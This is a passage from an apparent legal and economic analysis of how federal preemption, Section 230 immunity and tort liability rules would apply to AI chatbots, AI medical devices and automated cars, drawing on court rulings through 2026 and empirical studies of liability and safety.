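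In *Riegel*, Justice Scalia defended treating federal safety rules as a ceiling on what states can require. He argued that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it helped, so it may undervalue the benefits that the FDA took into account. This argument is strongest when the agency has carefully weighed the same risk that the plaintiff complains about.

Catherine Sharkey proposed in *Products Liability Preemption* (2008) that courts check the agency's record for what it decided about the risk at issue. Her approach explains much of what the Court has done. The Vermont trial judge in Levine's case found that the FDA had given the injection method only passing attention, while the EPA had studied glyphosate and cancer for decades.

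*Durnell* leaves unclear whether federal law preempts a claim about a risk that the EPA barely considered. Kavanaugh wrote that Monsanto was relying on the agency's "specific determination" about cancer warnings, which suggests that a company needs such a determination to block a claim. But most of his reasoning rests on the manufacturer's duty to use the approved label, and that duty is the same whether or not the EPA considered the risk.

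### If a federal agency approved AI models

Hjelmaas expects the decision to matter wherever a federal statute combines a similar approval system with a similar clause. Dechert lists existing laws that may qualify, including those on nonprescription drugs, cosmetics and nutrition labels. If Congress created an approval system for AI models, the same questions would arise, including how strict the review is.

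Suppose an agency approves a companion chatbot, including when it must end a conversation and refer the user to a crisis line. A family sues because the chatbot continued for too long. If Congress had copied the device clause and the developer needed permission to change the setting, the family would probably lose, as the Riegels did. If there were no preemption clause and developers could tighten safeguards immediately, the family would be closer to Levine's position, and the developer would have to show that the agency, knowing all the facts, had refused an earlier cutoff. If the agency had cleared the chatbot only because it resembled an older one, the family could rely on *Lohr*.

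The clause that applied to Roundup concerned labeling and packaging, so a similar clause for AI might shield a developer from claims about its safety notices but not from claims about its model's design. A parallel claim could survive if the developer had released a different version from the one the agency approved. It would be harder to sue a developer for hiding test results from the agency, because the Court held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that federal law displaces state claims that a company deceived the FDA to get a device onto the market.

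Frequent updates would also make the pesticide and device cases harder to apply, because those cases depend on a company's inability to change what the agency approved. A developer that needed permission for every update would have a strong preemption defense but would improve its model slowly, while one that could update freely would struggle to argue that federal law had stopped it from making the model safer.

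Justice Thomas joined the majority in *Durnell* but doubted whether an agency's decision counts as "Law" under the Supremacy Clause. No other justice joined his opinion. If the Court adopted this view, Congress itself might have to write the rules that displace state injury claims, which would be difficult for a technology that changes every few months.

### Medical devices that use AI

AI medical devices already go through federal review, and the route they take largely determines whether an injured patient can sue the manufacturer. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,000 entries in 2024. Roughly 97 percent had reached the market through clearance, about 3 percent through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and fewer than 1 percent through full premarket approval. Full approval was also rare among medical devices in general in 2005, when the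 FDA cleared 3,148 and fully approved 32, according to the opinion in *Riegel*.

Most patients injured by an AI device can therefore sue over its design, as Lohr did. If cleared software misses a stroke on a brain scan, the manufacturer usually cannot defend itself by citing the FDA's clearance. If the software had full approval, the patient would generally need to show that the manufacturer departed from what the FDA approved. In either case, the patient could still sue the doctor or hospital for malpractice. Levine, for example, had settled with her clinic before she sued Wyeth.

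The Supreme Court has never decided which rule applies to De Novo devices. The FDA authorized one such device, IDx-DR, which screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, in 2018. Manufacturers can argue that De Novo review is more like approval because the FDA reviews the device for safety and often sets special conditions for it. Patients can answer that the review is less demanding and that the conditions apply to a whole type of device, leaving the manufacturer to choose most of the design.

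Since 2022, federal law has also let the FDA authorize a plan for future changes, so that a manufacturer can retrain its software within stated limits without applying again. This weakens one of the reasons for protecting approved devices from state injury claims. For example, a company that could have retrained its model on more scans from older patients would find it harder to claim that the FDA had prevented it from changing the design. It would still argue that the FDA had approved the plan, including its limits.

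Some software that helps doctors make decisions is not legally a device if the doctor can independently check the basis for its advice. The device preemption clause doesn't apply to such software, so the manufacturer of a lightly regulated program may be more exposed to lawsuits than the manufacturer of a fully approved one. Whether that is sensible depends on how well FDA review replaces the pressure of lawsuits.

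### Automated driving

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for cars, and manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them. The agency can order a recall if it finds a defect, but cars do not need federal approval before sale. An automated car therefore has no equivalent of the catheter's approval or Roundup's label.

The preemption clause, as the U.S. Department of Justice quoted it in its brief in Geier's case, bars a state from setting a different standard for the "same aspect of performance" when a federal standard is in effect. NHTSA has standards for brakes, lights and airbags, but by 2025 it had issued none for how well automated driving software must drive. Even if it issues one, the savings clause keeps injury suits outside the preemption clause. The preemption clause therefore did not prevent a Florida jury from finding Tesla partly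 liable in 2025 for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system.

A manufacturer would need to show a conflict like the one over airbags. NHTSA might, for example, let automated cars detect pedestrians with cameras alone or with cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. If a pedestrian hit by a camera-only car sued because the car lacked lidar, the outcome could depend on how the agency had explained its rule years before the crash. If it had allowed both systems so that companies would test competing technologies and find the safest, the manufacturer could rely on *Geier*. If it had merely thought lidar too expensive to require, *Williamson* would favor the pedestrian. Meeting a standard that only set a minimum detection distance would not by itself defeat the claim.

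### When the federal government chooses not to regulate

*Null Preemption* (2010), by Jonathan Nash, another law professor, describes a more extreme possibility, in which federal law displaces state rules without putting any federal rule in their place. Unlike a floor or ceiling, null preemption leaves no standard in force, which could suit developers who want neither state nor federal rules for AI.

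The Court has said that a decision not to regulate can displace state law if it amounts to an authoritative judgment that an area is best left unregulated. But in 1988, in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum Corp.*, it held that a federal policy of leaving a market alone could not displace state law without a statute to support it. The Coast Guard's decision not to require propeller guards did not displace state law even though it followed a long study, and the Court gave no weight to the FDA's 2006 announcement about drug suits. State injury claims would probably survive if a federal agency studied chatbots and declined to regulate them, or if a president said that AI companies need freedom to innovate.

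Congress can create null preemption by statute. The boat safety act forbade state equipment rules "not identical" to a federal regulation, and in 1971 the Secretary of Transportation assumed that this displaced state rules even before any federal regulation existed. He exempted all existing state laws to avoid leaving boats without safety rules. The act also had a savings clause for injury suits, on which the Sprietsma family relied. A federal law that barred states from regulating AI, as several proposals discussed later would do, could preserve or remove injury claims, depending on whether it includes such a clause and how the clause is worded.

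## 1996 to 2026: immunity for online platforms

Congress came close to null preemption in 1996, when it enacted Section 230 as part of the Communications Decency Act. It blocked many state-law claims against online services and did not replace them with federal safety rules.

### Why it was risky to delete posts

A newspaper can be liable for a libel in a reader's letter that it prints, while a bookshop is usually liable for a libel in a book only if it knew or should have known about it. In the 1990s judges had to decide whether an online message board was more like a newspaper or a bookshop. In 1991 a federal judge in New York treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop because it did not review what people posted. A user of the financial message board on Prodigy, a rival service, later accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, for which the firm's founder eventually went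 to prison. In 1995 a New York state judge treated Prodigy like a newspaper, holding that it had become a publisher by setting rules for its boards and deleting offensive posts.

A service that removed some harmful posts was now worse off than one that removed none. Congress wanted to end this incentive not to moderate and to protect services that moderated in good faith, according to the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026).

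Section 230's main provision bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a single post can have two content providers. Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law. In 2018 Congress also exempted some sex-trafficking claims.

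### The three-part test

Many courts use a test that the Ninth Circuit set out in *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). Section 230 protects a defendant if:

1. it provides or uses an interactive computer service, which includes almost any website or app;
2. the claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker; and
3. somebody else provided the information.

Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo with nude photographs, and Yahoo left them up. Her negligence claim failed because deciding whether to remove a post is a publisher's job. She also said that a Yahoo employee had promised to take the profiles down, and the court let her sue over the broken promise because anyone can owe a duty to keep a promise. The second part of the test therefore depends on the duty behind the claim, so two claims over the same harm can have different results. The Ninth Circuit treats a claim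 as barred if a company could meet the duty only by monitoring what other people post.

### Zeran's phone number and Roommates.com's questions

Soon after the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with jokes about the attack and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received threatening calls, at one point about every two minutes. He told AOL about the advertisement and later argued that AOL, like a bookshop, became liable once it knew.

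In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the federal appeals court in Richmond held that Section 230 protects distributors as well as publishers. The court reasoned that if complaints could make a service liable, the service would have to investigate each one or delete whatever anyone objected to, and deleting takes less work. Other courts adopted this reading. Congress meant to protect services that moderate, but *Zeran* also protects a service that leaves up a post it knows is false and dangerous. Zeran could still sue whoever posted the advertisements, but nobody ever identified that person. Justice Thomas has argued since 2020 that courts have read the section too broadly.

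The Ninth Circuit set a limit on this immunity in 2008. Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site, required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children. Fair-housing groups said the questions were discriminatory. The court held that the company had helped develop the answers because it wrote the questions and made users choose from its menus. The company was not responsible for what users typed into a blank comments box, even if it was bigoted.

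On this view, a service loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The court gave the example of a message saying that a named person did not steal some artwork. A website can correct the spelling and keep its protection, but it loses that protection if it deletes the word "not", because it has then helped create the libel. The housing groups still lost in 2012, when the court decided that the fair-housing law does not cover the choice of a roommate.

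### Dangerous designs

Matthew Herrick tried to avoid Section 230 by suing the dating app Grindr over its design. His former boyfriend had impersonated him on the app and sent a stream of men to his home and workplace expecting sex. Herrick said the app was defective because it lacked common tools for detecting and blocking abusive accounts. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of these claims, reasoning that the harm came from the former boyfriend's messages and that Herrick was in effect asking Grindr to police them.

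*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) reached the opposite result. Three young men died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car hit a tree after reaching 123 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. Many users believed the app would reward them for going over 100. The Ninth Circuit let parents sue for negligent design because Snap had built the filter itself and could have made it safer without reading anyone's messages.

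Section 230 still bars some design claims after *Lemmon*. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit held that it barred claims against Grindr by a plaintiff who was raped at 15 by adult men he had met through the app. The court thought his design claims depended on the company's duty to control communication between users.

### Recommendations

Platforms also decide which posts each person sees. Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, died in the Islamic State attacks in Paris in 2015, and her family sued Google because YouTube had recommended the group's videos. At the Supreme Court argument, Justice Kagan asked whether changing the law was "something for Congress to do", according to *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*. The Court declined to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) because it had just rejected a similar terrorism claim against Twitter and thought the family's claim would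 probably fail for the same reasons.

Nylah Anderson died at ten attempting a choking dare that TikTok had recommended to her. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let her mother sue. The Supreme Court had recently said that a platform's choices about what to show can be its own expression under the First Amendment. The appeals court concluded that the recommendation was therefore TikTok's speech and did not come from "another" provider. A weakness of this reasoning is that publishers also ordinarily select other people's material, and Section 230 protects publishing. In 2025, the appeals court in Richmond rejected a similar claim by the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting.

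The platforms benefit from calling a feed their own expression under the First Amendment while emphasizing under Section 230 that users wrote the posts. In August 2026 Judge Edward Davila let California enforce restrictions on addictive feeds for minors, calling such feeds a mirror of users' interests and not the platforms' speech. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) points out that a feed that merely reflects users should then qualify for Section 230. Davila did not decide that question, and the platforms have appealed.

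### The Ninth Circuit's ruling on early appeals

In thousands of suits in a federal court in California, plaintiffs accuse Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, held that Section 230 barred some of the claims and let others proceed. Meta appealed immediately. A defendant must normally wait until the case ends to appeal, but courts make an exception for some rulings that would be useless to appeal later. For example, an official with immunity from suit has a right to avoid trial, which an appeal after the trial can't restore.

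On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 provides a defense to liability, not immunity from suit, so a court can correct a mistake about that defense after trial. Meta had relied on a clause saying that "no cause of action may be brought" under an inconsistent state law. Judge Nguyen read the clause as ordinary preemption and noted that Congress has explicitly granted immunity "from suit" in other statutes. The Tenth Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

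The ruling leaves the scope of Section 230 unchanged, and trial judges can still dismiss claims at the start. But a platform that loses its motion to dismiss now has to pay for document searches, witness interviews and perhaps a trial before it can appeal, unless the judge permits an earlier appeal. If this would cost a small forum $2 million and the plaintiff would settle for $300,000, the forum may well settle, even if it would have won on appeal.

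Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, Cope (2026) objects in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that services of every size will find it harder to end such suits early. EFF compares platforms to public officials, who can appeal immediately because the public benefits when they act without fear of lawsuits. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief on the other side, argues that if platforms could do the same, they could make a case longer and more expensive by appealing each decision separately. Meta's appeal took more than a year and a half. The court's reading of the statute seems sound, but it does impose costs on small services. Trial judges could reduce those costs by permitting early appeals in close cases.

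### The social media verdicts and Meta's settlement

Two juries had already found against platforms in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a young woman who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood said their designs had addicted her and damaged her mental health. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it to punish the companies. The judge had told jurors not to blame the companies for what other users posted, so they had to decide the case on design features such as endless scrolling.

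In New Mexico, jurors ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million in civil penalties, finding that it had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). On August 6, after a second phase of the trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. He also limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month and ordered restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots. Meta said it would appeal. The two sums total $942 million, and Meta earned about $60 billion in 2025, according to AP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026), so the total equals about six days of Meta's earnings.

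Crowell & Moring reports that Biedscheid found Section 230 does not protect product design, algorithms or features meant to hold users' attention. But he did not order changes to autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendations. According to ABC News, he thought such changes would be unfair because competitors use the same features. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) adds that he thought an order to change the algorithms might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment. If such an order does conflict with Section 230, the law can still limit what a court orders a platform to do after the platform has lost.

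The states' suit against Meta went to trial in Oakland the week after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. On August 26 the state attorneys general announced a $17 billion settlement of claims by 47 states (Ortutay 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez 2026) puts the maximum at $16.8 billion. The larger figure is about 8 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

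Under the proposed terms, Meta would cap the time children spend on its platforms each day and stop sending them notifications during school hours. Gonzalez Rogers had held in 2023 that Section 230 barred individual plaintiffs' design claims over the lack of default time limits. The states therefore negotiated a protection whose absence could not have supported a design claim by an injured child. Because the states settled, no appeals court will decide how Section 230 applied to their claims.

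### Whether a model's answer comes from "another"

A chatbot easily meets the first part of the test, since it is an online service with many users. Whether the second part is met depends on the claim. A libel claim treats the developer as a speaker, but a claim that an AI agent deleted a customer's files does not concern publishing. For most claims about what a model writes, the dispute is over the third part.

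The case against protecting AI developers starts with the words "in whole or in part". Even if the user and the people who wrote the training data contributed to an answer, the developer's system composed it, so the developer is at least partly responsible. Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, said in 2023 that when ChatGPT creates content that someone challenges as illegal, the section "will not be a defense", according to Reason's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* contrasts generated answers with traditional search results, which show links and excerpts from the sites that first published the material. Section 230 was meant to protect websites that can't check every post by millions of strangers, and that purpose fits AI developers badly because they train and test the system that writes the answers.

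Defenders of Section 230 protection for AI say a model only rearranges what others have provided. The lawyer Jess Miers argued in 2023 that a chatbot resembles a search engine or an autocomplete tool, because it responds to a user's request with patterns drawn from other people's writing. The statute gives this argument some support, since its definition of a protected service includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content". American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* observes that the training data, the model's design and the user's prompt all shape the output, which makes it hard to say who created it.

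The word "digest" helps developers show that a chatbot is an interactive computer service, but such a service can still create content of its own, which Section 230 does not protect. At the *Gonzalez* argument, Justice Gorsuch suggested that a system that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond digesting content and is not protected. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that many legal experts agree that a chatbot's output is its developer's own speech.

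### Quotations, summaries, answers and images

The artwork example from the *Roommates.com* case suggests asking where the harmful part of an output came from. A developer's argument for immunity is strongest when a model quotes a web page exactly and links to it. If the page falsely calls a dentist a thief, the falsehood came from the page, as it would in an ordinary search result. The argument is weaker when the model invents the quotation, because nobody else wrote it.

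Summaries fall in between. In 2016 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati protected Google after a search excerpt ran together text from two unrelated court cases, so that Colin O'Kroley's name appeared beside the words "indecency with a child". In 2019 the appeals court in Washington protected Google when it turned scam locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map. A developer could cite both decisions if its model accurately condensed a false article. They would help much less if the article reported an acquittal and the summary left it out.

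A chatbot's answer can be false even when every source is accurate. If one page describes Jeffery Battle and another describes the terrorist with the similar name, a model that merges them produces an accusation that appears on neither page. The chatbot writes a new sentence saying that the two men are the same person. Google's excerpt in O'Kroley's case, which a developer might cite as a comparison, instead showed fragments of existing text, with dots marking the gaps.

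Images are the hardest case. If a student uploads a classmate's photograph and asks for a nude version, the developer can compare its model to photo-editing software, because the student chose the victim and the unlawful purpose. The classmate can reply that the picture itself is unlawful, that the model made it, and that the law allows the same content to have two providers.

| Output | Source of the harmful part | Is protection likely? |
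|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation of a false page | The page's author | Yes |
| Faithful summary of a false page | The page's author | Probably |
| Summary that introduces an error | The model | Probably not |
| Answer that merges two people | The model | Probably not |
| Sexual image made at a user's request | The user and the model | Unsettled |

Sexual images of minors made with Grok, the chatbot offered on X, caused an outcry. In January 2026, *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) reported that it was still undecided whether a model creates such material or merely hosts it. A federal judge in California has since refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action by women over Grok deepfakes, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

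### The rulings so far

The closest rulings concern advertisements. In 2024 a federal judge in San Jose let the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest proceed with his lawsuit against Meta over scam ads that used his likeness. The judge accepted that Meta's software might have contributed to the fraud by adjusting the ads' appearance to attract more attention.

Judge Richard Seeborg, of the same federal district, went further on March 24, 2026, in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*. Investors had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing fraudulent ads on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's idea, such as a promise of enormous weekly returns, into a series of ads with new text and images. Seeborg acknowledged that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers, but held that the wording was "still the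 creation of Meta", according to Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026). That reasoning would undercut the argument that a prompt makes the user the only author.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*. Those plaintiffs said that scammers had used their likenesses in fake endorsements and that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Seeborg held that Section 230 protected Meta because the scammers alone had created the false endorsements. Under his two rulings, Meta can lose that protection if its software helps write a false ad, but not if the software only distributes it.

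*Bouck* is limited authority. Seeborg assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and other courts need not follow him, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) points out. In June he dismissed the case under SLUSA, the 1998 law on securities class actions, and in July another judge dismissed two similar suits for the same reason. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) nevertheless says courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the start of a case. Blavin was one of the defense lawyers in the Ninth Circuit appeal.

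Companies that host or moderate other people's posts have done better in court. In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal judge in California held that a website keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses generative AI to moderate content, Crowell & Moring reports. Judge John Mendez ruled that Section 230 barred a California law requiring platforms to remove election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. The users' use of AI did not matter because the platforms had not made the videos.

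### Defendants that have not used the defense

Some developers have chosen not to test whether Section 230 protects them. Character.AI did not invoke it when asking the court to dismiss the *Garcia* suit, relying partly on the First Amendment instead. When the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a false ChatGPT answer, the company did not rely on Section 230 and won in 2025 on ordinary libel grounds. Later that year, however, it listed Section 230 among its defenses in its response to the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

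Elon Musk's companies have made different legal arguments in different roles. X, which hosts posts, cited Section 230 in its 2025 challenge to Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, according to The Star's *Musk's X sues to block Minnesota 'deepfake' law over free speech concerns* (2025). xAI, which makes Grok, relied only on the First Amendment when it challenged Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools in July 2026, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. A federal judge refused to block that law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and xAI has appealed.

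## 1975 to 2025: what limits on liability did to safety and innovation

Section 230, preemption, arbitration clauses and damage caps all reduce what a company can expect to pay for the harm it causes. Economists have studied the effects of such limits mostly in medicine, small aircraft and medical devices, where lawmakers or courts changed the rules for some people and not others.

### How liability changes a company's choices

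Suppose a company can spend $4 million on a precaution that would prevent $10 million of expected harm (the cost of each possible accident multiplied by its probability). If the company had to pay for all the harm, it would take the precaution and save $6 million overall. If it had to pay for only 30 percent, the precaution would save it just $3 million in payments, less than the $4 million spent, so it would skip the precaution. Economists call this under-deterrence. The company would take the precaution only if it had to pay for more than 40 percent of the harm, so a reform that raised the share from 10 to 30 percent would compensate more victims without making this product safer.

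Liability can also deter products whose benefits exceed their harms. Suppose a product earns its maker $2 million, gives its users $12 million in benefits beyond what they pay, and causes $5 million of harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent.

| Millions of dollars | Maker | Users | Injured people | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sold, no liability | 2 | 12 | −5 | 9 |
| Sold, full liability | −3 | 12 | 0 | 9 |
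| Not sold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full liability only moves the $5 million loss from the injured people to the maker. But the maker would then lose money, so it would withdraw the product and society would give up $9 million, a result called over-deterrence. The maker could avoid this by charging users at least $3 million more, which they would gladly pay, but that is hard if the product is free or many of its benefits go to people who aren't customers. Negligence law should also prevent over-deterrence, because a maker that took every worthwhile precaution owes nothing. The danger is greater under strict liability, or when juries make mistakes and innocent defendants have large legal bills.

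In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety regulation. Lawsuits work better when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, and they can be cheaper because nobody needs a court until someone is hurt. Regulation works better when victims seldom sue, or when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. The case for lawsuits over AI harms is that developers know much more about their models than any agency does. However, regulation may be needed for harms such as AI-written scams, because the victim may never learn whose model wrote the scam. *Product and Occupational Liability* (Viscusi 1991) argued that regulators are also better than courts at judging designs.

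Shavell later called a company's inability to pay the "judgment-proof problem". Suppose the $10 million of expected harm is a 10 percent chance of a $100 million accident, and the company is a start-up with $20 million. It can lose at most $20 million, so its expected loss is $2 million, and it will skip the $4 million precaution even if every victim can sue. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer can observe precautions and charge careful companies less.

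### Malpractice caps and patient safety

Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, examined a tenth of the births recorded from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their tort laws in that period. They measured how outcomes in each county changed when the law did, allowing for each state's own trend. Caps on noneconomic damages increased preventable complications, such as excessive bleeding, by 6 percent and cesarean sections by about 5 percent, while limits on joint and several liability reduced complications by 13 percent and cesareans by about 7 percent.

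Their explanation is that a cap reduces what a doctor pays for a mistake, while limiting joint liability makes it harder for the doctor to shift the damages to the hospital. The laws had no effect on complications that doctors can't prevent, such as breech births, which makes it less likely that the other results are a coincidence. They also had no effect on Apgar scores, which rate a newborn's condition. The result for caps comes from estimating all the reforms together and changes when caps are estimated alone, possibly because states often adopted both kinds of reform at once and the effects offset each other.

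*Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?* (Yang, Studdert and Subramanian, 2012) found no link between tort reforms and adverse birth outcomes. It concluded that fear of lawsuits may make obstetricians take more precautions than are worthwhile. An influential 1996 study of elderly heart patients, by Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, had found that tort reforms reduced spending without significantly affecting health.

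Hospital records give stronger evidence that caps reduce safety. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, compared hospitals in five states that capped noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals in other states. Preventable adverse events became more common after the caps, by an estimated 16 percent according to Medical Xpress (2022). A summary from Zabinski's employer describes the result more narrowly, as an increase in certain nonfatal events. Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reviewed an earlier draft and called the wider evidence on whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive".

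These studies may understate how a software company would respond. Insurers pay almost all malpractice awards, and they usually base premiums on a doctor's specialty and location rather than individual record. As Currie and MacLeod note, doctors therefore mainly fear the stress, lost time and reputational damage of a lawsuit. An AI developer may have to pay much of an award itself, and one change to its model can affect hundreds of millions of people.

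### Accidental deaths

By contrast, Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, estimated that tort reforms led to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000, or between 2 and 3 percent of the total. They compared states' accidental death rates as tort laws changed, excluding motor vehicle accidents from all figures. They suggest that lower liability costs make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and that people may take more care when they are less able to sue. Caps on noneconomic damages and product-liability reforms were associated with fewer deaths, while laws that reduce awards when a victim's own insurance has already paid were associated with more.

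By contrast, *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2006) linked the reforms of 1980 to 2000 to about 7,500 additional motor vehicle deaths in total. The consumer group Public Citizen, which opposes limits on lawsuits, dismissed a draft of the other study as "junk science" in *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005).

The price explanation is more plausible for local services such as medical care than for medicines and safety equipment, most of which companies sell nationwide. A reform in Ohio should hardly change what a smoke detector costs there. Death rates also depend on many other things that differ between states, and many fatal falls and drownings leave the family with nobody to sue.

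Anyone studying AI liability state by state would face a similar difficulty. A chatbot is usually much the same in Texas as in New York, so a cap in one state would change the developer's incentives only slightly, and any resulting change in the model would reach users in both states. Researchers would then see no difference between the states, even if liability mattered a great deal.

### Small aircraft

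Annual sales of small aircraft in the United States fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that the industry's liability expenses rose 775 percent between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90 percent fall in sales to this increase. Pilots kept flying old planes or built their own, which crash more often. Nelson and Drews estimate that the aging of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000.

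If they are right, liability meant to make flying safer made it more dangerous. But fuel prices, a recession and the loss of a tax credit also hurt sales in those years, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the lawsuits.

A 1994 law barred most suits against manufacturers of small planes more than 18 years old, which allowed a cleaner test of how liability affects safety. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to study how owners and pilots behave when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*. The manufacturers had sold these planes long before and no longer controlled them, so the improvement must have come from owners and pilots taking more care.

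That feature makes the study convincing about pilots but a poor guide to AI. A developer can change a hosted model at any time, so a similar time bar would weaken the developer's incentive to take care as well as strengthening users' incentive. Pilots also have training, can inspect their planes and risk their own lives if they are careless. A 14-year-old using a chatbot can't inspect the model, and people whom an AI system defames or defrauds may never have used it.

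### Research spending and new products

*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared the liability costs of American manufacturers with their research spending. At the sample's average liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent, but at very high costs it reduced research. Moderate liability gives companies a reason to invent safer products, while extreme liability makes new products unprofitable. However, the study compared firms at roughly one time, and companies that work with risky new technologies may have both high insurance bills and large research budgets without one causing the other.

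In 2017, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that medical-device patenting fell significantly when states reduced doctors' malpractice liability, perhaps because doctors became less interested in safer equipment.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that liability did discourage innovation in medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. DuPont and other large suppliers earned very little from implants compared with what a lawsuit could cost, so many stopped selling materials to implant makers. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. Even excluding jaw and breast implants, the products at the center of the litigation, implant patenting fell by 36 percent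 relative to other devices. It also fell among American firms relative to foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from liability unless they took part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but their estimate does not subtract the cost of the injuries that some of those devices would have caused.

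They suggest that the same thing could happen in AI, where small companies often depend on large suppliers. If a start-up builds a medical chatbot on a general model and goes bankrupt after a patient dies, the family will seek compensation from the model's developer. A developer that earns $50,000 a year from the start-up might stop serving medical customers rather than risk a $10 million verdict. Unlike DuPont, the developer may be able to see how customers use its product and add safeguards. An exemption as broad as the one for polymers would remove its reason to add them.

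Mass lawsuits against device makers themselves had more limited effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending mass litigation over one type of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. The drop was about half as large for competitors making the same type of device. The litigation lasted seven years on average, but applications recovered within about two years of its end. Patenting did not slow, and neither did applications for other types of device.

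One reason for the delay is that plaintiffs may use a redesign as evidence that the old design was defective. A developer that updates its model every week could not wait seven years, though it might hold back a particular feature, such as voice conversations for teenagers. The effects might also spread further than they did with devices, because many products can depend on a single AI model.

Devices introduced during or after the lawsuits seemed safer, with fewer reported deaths and injuries. The economists did not know how many patients had used each device, so lower sales could explain part of the drop. But deaths and injuries also made up a smaller share of all reported problems, which lower sales alone would not explain.

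The study also found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports of device problems increased, but not as hidden reports increased. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA received 5.8 million of these hidden reports through a program whose data it did not publish. AI companies hold most of the records of how their products fail, so many harmful failures may never lead to a lawsuit even where no legal barrier exists.

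### Device safety after *Riegel*

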